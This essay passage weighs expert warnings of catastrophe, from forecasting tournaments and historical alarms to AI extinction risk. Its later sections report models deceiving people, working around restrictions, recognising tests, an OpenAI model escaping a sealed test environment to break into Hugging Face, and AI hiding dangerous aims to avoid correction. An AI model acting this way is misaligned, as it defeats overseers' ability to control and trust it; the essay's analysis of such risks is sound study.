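Four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if they looked for support for what they already believed, knowing that events could not prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the debate format, which relied on slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply.

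The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a second attempt, with a smaller group and only AI as its subject. Researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried side, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other.

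Two people who trust each other's honesty and share the same evidence should reach closer estimates than these. Either the forecasters didn't trust each other's judgement, or their estimates depended on things they couldn't put into an argument. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Few people are experts in all three, so each estimate probably reflects, in part, a general outlook on the world. Worried experts on different subjects may therefore be less independent than they look.

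The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated such dangers as among the world's most urgent problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were more likely to drop out, too (51% compared with 19%). The median expert in the tournament may therefore have been more worried than the median person in those fields. But the superforecasters were also a selected group, known for their forecasts on short-range questions, where predicting little change is usually a good answer.

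The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the Institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% with one wording and about one in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Experts who have thought about the subject before are probably less affected by wording, but nobody knows by how much.

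### Scoring the near-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, counting each date separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

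Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. They had estimated how likely AI systems were to reach particular scores on three standard tests, and to achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. All four happened, but experts had given them an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

On climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In all these cases, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where change was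 fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. If experts tend to expect more from the technologies they work on, that would explain both results without any special insight on their part.

Newer results on AI look similar. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts less. But the experts still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In 2025 the Institute began regularly surveying a fixed panel of experts, whose median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially,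 by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

They also found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which readers can see when a newspaper prints only the median.

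### From the next few years to the next century

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about 2024 had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were neither clearly more worried nor clearly less worried than the rest. Accuracy about 2024 therefore gives little reason to trust one side's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

The absence of a disaster so far does little to help choose between them either. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and another at 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022. The first estimate implies a 99.76% chance of surviving any three years, and the second implies 99.96%. Three years without a disaster therefore favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.002. If nothing happens before 2050, the factor will still be only about 1.02.

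Short-term questions can test the steps of an argument. Some superforecasters were calm about AI because they expected slow progress. The scores count against that reason, but they don't show whether very capable AI would cause a catastrophe. Early scores can also mislead, because events can prove a forecast of slow change wrong at any time, while a forecast of fast change fails only when its deadline passes. The questions that resolve in 2030 will give a fairer comparison.

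The organisers knew about these limits before they began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The 22 people in the later debate spent much of their time looking for such stand-ins. The answer to their best question about events before 2030 could be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

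Old forecasts are not much help. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for lessons in past forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead. Its researcher found that the forecasts were often too vague to score, and that the information needed to check them could be hard to find.

### Signs an outsider can check

Because track records provide so little evidence about rare disasters, an outsider has to judge how the specialists reached their view. The five cases suggest four things to look for, though picking clues from them with hindsight carries the same risk that Mazur ran with 31 cases.

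All five warnings, even Ehrlich's, stated a mechanism, so stating one proves little, but the lack of one is a bad sign. The scientists who expected an influenza pandemic every eleven years had only a pattern in a few dates. A mechanism is most useful when specialists divide it into steps, because outsiders can then see which step is in dispute. For nuclear winter, the dispute is about the soot rather than its effect on sunlight.

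Specialists' agreement is easier to judge when their warning makes intermediate predictions that someone can measure. James Anderson looked for chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere and found it. Tests on volunteers showed that laboratory bacteria did not settle in the gut. Suppose a result is 90% likely if the danger is real and 30% likely if it is not. Finding that result raises the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 25%, and it can be found decades before any disaster.

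Thompson and Schneider sharply reduced the first estimate of nuclear winter's severity and kept working on the subject. The points researchers still agreed on afterwards deserved more trust, because they had seen that a colleague could object. Ehrlich told his readers to ignore critics in his field. Unanimity is harder to interpret. It may mean that the evidence is overwhelming, that people fear the consequences of dissent, or, as at President Ford's meeting on swine flu, that nobody asked for a numerical estimate.

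Agreement among specialists deserves more weight when their estimates change in response to data. The Academy's ozone forecasts went up and down as chemists measured reaction rates, whereas Ehrlich's revised edition mainly postponed the predicted famine by a decade. But a changed estimate doesn't always mean that forecasters have learned something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The change could reflect learning or the old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away. Different people may also have answered the two surveys.

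The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* removes that last doubt because it surveyed a fixed panel. Members rated how important AI would prove on a scale with steps such as "technology of the decade" and "technology of the century". Between the first and eighth waves, 74% stayed within one point of their original answer. But the share of experts whose most likely outcome was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and among superforecasters it replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice. Events had changed some members' forecasts, which months of debate in the tournament had mostly failed to do.

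The warning about gene splicing had all four signs, yet ordinary work with K-12 turned out to be safe. The signs identify fields whose specialists would stop worrying if the danger were absent, as most of the biologists did within about five years. They don't show that a warning is true, but the concern of such specialists deserves more weight for as long as they hold it.

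## Applying the record to warnings about AI

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, critics compared Coxon to Paul Ehrlich.

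### The argument from failed predictions

Sceptics argue that the warning about AI deserves little belief because it resembles past predictions of catastrophe that failed. The CSIS commentary dismisses the fear of AI as another in a line of panics that all proved unfounded. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) groups Coxon with Ehrlich on famine, Greta Thunberg on climate and President Carter on oil. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) cites a British prime minister who, after the First World War, expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. He also cites Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that a nuclear world war was coming and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

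The warning about CFCs was right, so the claim that all such warnings were wrong is false. Most of the predictions on these lists failed, but the compilers were looking for failures. Some entries also look worse than they were because the compiler dropped or overlooked a condition. Carter said the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s if demand kept rising by 5% a year, which it did not. In the sentence attributed to Thunberg, five years is the deadline for humanity to stop using fossil fuels, not the date by which it would go extinct.

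Few of Mueller's examples came from a specialist community. They include a prime minister, a novelist and an ambassador giving their opinions about war. Morgenthau is a stronger example because he was a leading scholar of international relations and, according to Mueller, far from unusual in his pessimism. Nearly half a century without a nuclear war refutes his certainty, but it doesn't establish Mueller's conclusion that the international system has been quite stable. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1979, the world would have had about a 62% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

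The AI warning resembles Mueller's examples mainly in the size of the harm. It is closer to the warning about gene splicing, which also came from people working on the technology, and to the one about nuclear winter, where the harm also comes at the end of a long chain of steps. As with mirror bacteria, fully testing the warning would mean causing the disaster.

The nearest precedent may be from the Second World War, when physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, because the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an advanced AI system, so neither side of the debate about AI can settle it that way.

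Sceptics have a better argument that doesn't depend on a list of past warnings. No technology has yet killed even a tenth of humanity, so estimates of the chance that one soon will should start low. If the starting estimate is 1%, evidence that is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not raises it to only about 9%.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) attacks the authority of the people giving the warning. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks working in the industry gives them no special insight. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon cited a widely reported incident at OpenAI, which Ball says he could have cited himself. Ball also says Hubinger's 10% seems to have no basis.

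Ball is right that the number isn't based on observed frequencies. But even a rough number lets people see how far they disagree. The experts who advised President Ford on swine flu never found out how far apart they were. Calling the danger a fantasy also implies a very low probability, and Ball gives no method for estimating that either.

### Dangers that people averted

The opposing argument is that people heeded the warnings about ozone and the Year 2000 problem and the harm never came, so they should heed warnings about AI too. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the software repairs as a success against a "similarly inevitable catastrophe" and expresses hope that the world will handle AI the same way.

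These cases are as hand-picked as Mueller's. The calm in Italy and South Korea is also good evidence that much of the Year 2000 danger was smaller than feared, so "inevitable catastrophe" is too strong. Even two real successes would show only that early action can work, not that the danger from AI is real.

Readers who commented on the post saw important differences between the Year 2000 problem and other dangers, and these also apply to AI. Engineers could set a clock forward to see what would happen if nobody acted. A repaired program stayed repaired, and the work had a known end date. AI developers keep releasing new models, which can have new faults, and nobody knows when the danger would end. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

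Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Most people who warn about AI would agree, since they are asking society to make that decision. But the claim also supports a good sceptical reply, which is that people usually respond when a danger becomes visible, so a forecast that assumes they will do nothing exaggerates the harm. The simulation of a world without the ozone treaty probably did this. The reply holds only if the danger becomes visible early enough to act.

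### Extinctions that nobody could record

Defenders of the AI warning often point out that every past prediction of human extinction was bound to look like a failure, because nobody would have been left to record a success. This is true, and it weakens the complaint that such predictions have always been wrong. But it does not excuse most of the entries on the sceptics' lists, which predicted events such as famines and oil shortages that many people would have survived and could have recorded.

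Humanity's survival is still some evidence that past dangers were imaginary. If humanity had faced ten dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction, it would have had only about a 35% chance of surviving them all. If the dangers had been imaginary, it would certainly have survived, so survival is nearly three times as likely in that case.

John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that we should not ignore our survival, although some philosophers object that we could not have observed anything else. A prisoner who finds that fifty marksmen have all missed him should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. The comparison is less exact for dangers that passed before we were born, because the prisoner was alive before the shots. Philosophers still argue about those cases.

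This dispute matters less than it seems for judging warnings about AI, because specialist communities have seldom warned of extinction. Lesser disasters are a better guide because they leave witnesses. The record of those disasters supports starting from a low probability, but it can't show how much a new kind of technology should raise that probability.

### Who gives the warning, and who disagrees

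In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It gives no mechanism, probability or date, and a list of signatures doesn't show what share of the field agrees.

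Surveys give a better idea of that share. In 2023 Katja Grace, who also wrote the Asilomar case study, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

In the next survey, of 1,580 researchers in 2024, more than half put the chance of the same outcome at 10% or higher, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). The median estimate had therefore at least doubled, though some of the change could come from different people answering. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the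 most advanced AI.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, they answered a question nearly identical to the one researchers answered in 2023, and their median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. People who go to hear about a danger are a poor sample, and the same may be true to a lesser degree of researchers who choose to answer a survey about it.

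Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. The figure in the title of Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) comes from a University College London survey that let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. It doesn't contradict Grace's results, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still write about fraud or lost jobs when asked what worries her.

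The dissenters include prominent specialists. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the danger of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but rejects the idea that it will end humanity by 2030. Most of the field thinks the danger is worth taking seriously but does not agree that catastrophe is likely.

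### Mechanism, size, date and condition

The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, an idea that *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to design a better successor, which does the same, until the newest system is far more capable than its developers. If its aims differ from those they intended, it may hide the difference until no one can stop it.

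The best-known detailed version is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes its darker ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker remarks that 2027 is only weeks away, but the group gave 2027 as the most likely year for the leap in AI's abilities, not for the deaths. In an update this November, the group still expected an AI able to match the research staff of an AI company sometime in 2027.

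Individual researchers have given their own odds. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quote several of them.

| Researcher | Harm | Chance | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | over 10% | within ten years | none stated |
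| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher | misaligned AI ends normal life, by death, enslavement or war | maybe 20% | about November 2027 | none stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | human extinction | 70% | within three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | everyone dies | about 50% | no date | none stated |

Mueller expects that if people are still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction will boast of having been 90% right. He has a point, because someone who now thinks Hubinger's figure and a figure near zero are equally likely to be correct should still give Hubinger's a 47% chance after ten uneventful years. Uneventful years would count more against Williams's forecast. Three of them without regulation or a slowdown should lower an undecided person's belief in it from 50% to about 23%.

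*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more testable forecast, from 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of harm over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual, and the rest more than 5%. Added together, these chances imply that at least two of the 24 would be expected to cause a catastrophe, although one event might count under several headings. The threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction. A loss of $100 billion was enough, which is less than a third of what IDC estimated the world had spent on the Year 2000 problem.

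The experts also rated the same harms assuming that governments and companies take practical precautions, and the number rated above 10% fell from 18 to five. This is close to an advance estimate of how much mitigation would help, which the earlier cases lacked. It will make the outcome easier to interpret if few of the harms have occurred by 2030.

### When the people who warn also build

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help slow the release of the most advanced models, according to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026). Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026) describes the aim as an international framework that could slow development if the risks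 outpace human oversight.

The biologists who called for caution over gene splicing stopped their own experiments first. The signatories of the AI warning asked for outside help to slow down, presumably because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. Berg's colleagues also competed with one another, but they had no investors or products to protect. People who issue a warning but keep building give up less than Berg did, so their warning is weaker evidence. Coxon's resignation is a better comparison to Berg's decision to stop.

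Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write "AI 2027", replies that academics with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it also means many of them were worried before they had seen any advanced system, so their concern is not simply a response to what they have found inside the laboratories.

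AI researchers also share a weakness with the biologists at Asilomar, who knew their technique much better than they knew epidemics. People who train AI models can judge how fast the models are improving, but they have no special knowledge of biological weapons or of how governments behave in an emergency, and the last steps of the scenario depend on both.

### Which links researchers have tested

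AI is already very good at research problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that it is less good at open-ended research and that the gap is growing. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that AI agents had written on their own. The tests covered only the models of the time, and the team plans to repeat them with better ones.

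Nobody has observed the next link, in which each improvement makes the following one come faster until humans can no longer control the progress. The time needed for experiments or a shortage of computer chips could prevent it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether it can happen.

Researchers have tested the link about unintended aims more thoroughly. In evaluations published by AI companies and outside groups, models have deceived people, worked around restrictions and taken harmful steps to finish a task. In 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

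The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames OpenAI's poor security. Its engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and they could have shut the model down at any time if they had been watching. Her account is compatible with the warning, because careless supervision is one way people might lose control. The incident shows that a model can do serious things its developers never wanted, but it doesn't show that a model could keep going against people trying to stop it, which remains untested at dangerous levels of ability.

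The last step in the warnings about AI is that everyone dies. Nobody can test that step as a whole, but researchers can measure parts of it, such as how much a model helps someone who wants to make a dangerous virus.

When a scenario depends on many steps, small disagreements about each step make a large difference to the overall probability. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole scenario has a 3% chance. At 80% per step, the chance is 33%. Two people who differ modestly on every step could therefore end up about as far apart as the median researcher in 2023 and the most worried bloggers. There may also be more than one route to disaster, which a single sequence of steps leaves out.

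Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. A new drug, for instance, still needs clinical trials, however quickly an AI discovers it. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the wish to protect existing institutions from change. Such delays are a strong objection to predictions that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. They are a weaker objection to the extinction scenario, because an AI system trying to do harm would not wait for a regulator's approval, though it would still need equipment and time.

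They also want many defences against AI's dangers, of which alignment is only one, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Measures such as better disease surveillance and more secure software would be useful even if the extinction warning is wrong, so they are justified at a much lower probability of extinction than a long halt to AI development would be.

### What would count as evidence before a disaster

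The warning would be stronger if open-ended research by AI agents began to be accepted by reviewers who don't know who wrote it. It would also be stronger if progress sped up at a company whose human staff and supply of chips had hardly grown, which would be the most direct sign of self-improvement, or if misbehaviour became more common or harder to detect in more capable models despite training against it. It would be even more alarming if operators tried to stop a system and failed, even briefly.

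Other results would weaken it. If AI did most of the research at the leading companies for several years and progress did not speed up, the claim that AI research leads to runaway progress would look doubtful. If no AI could match a company's researchers by 2030, the AI Futures Project would have been wrong about the timing, though the mechanism might still be real. A steady fall in misbehaviour during ordinary use, where models have no cues that they are being tested, would also be reassuring.

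Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad, because a system with dangerous aims might behave well to avoid correction. But someone who treats misbehaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment can't learn anything from how the system behaves. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a secret aim and asking a separate team to find it.

Suppose that 10% of advanced models have dangerous aims, and that 90% of safe models pass an inspection. If dangerous models pass just as often, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is still 10%. If inspectors catch 80% of dangerous models, that chance falls to about 2.4%. Researchers can measure how many inspectors catch now, by planting dangerous aims in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. The measured rate will probably be too high, because planted aims may be easier to find than ones that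 arise by accident.
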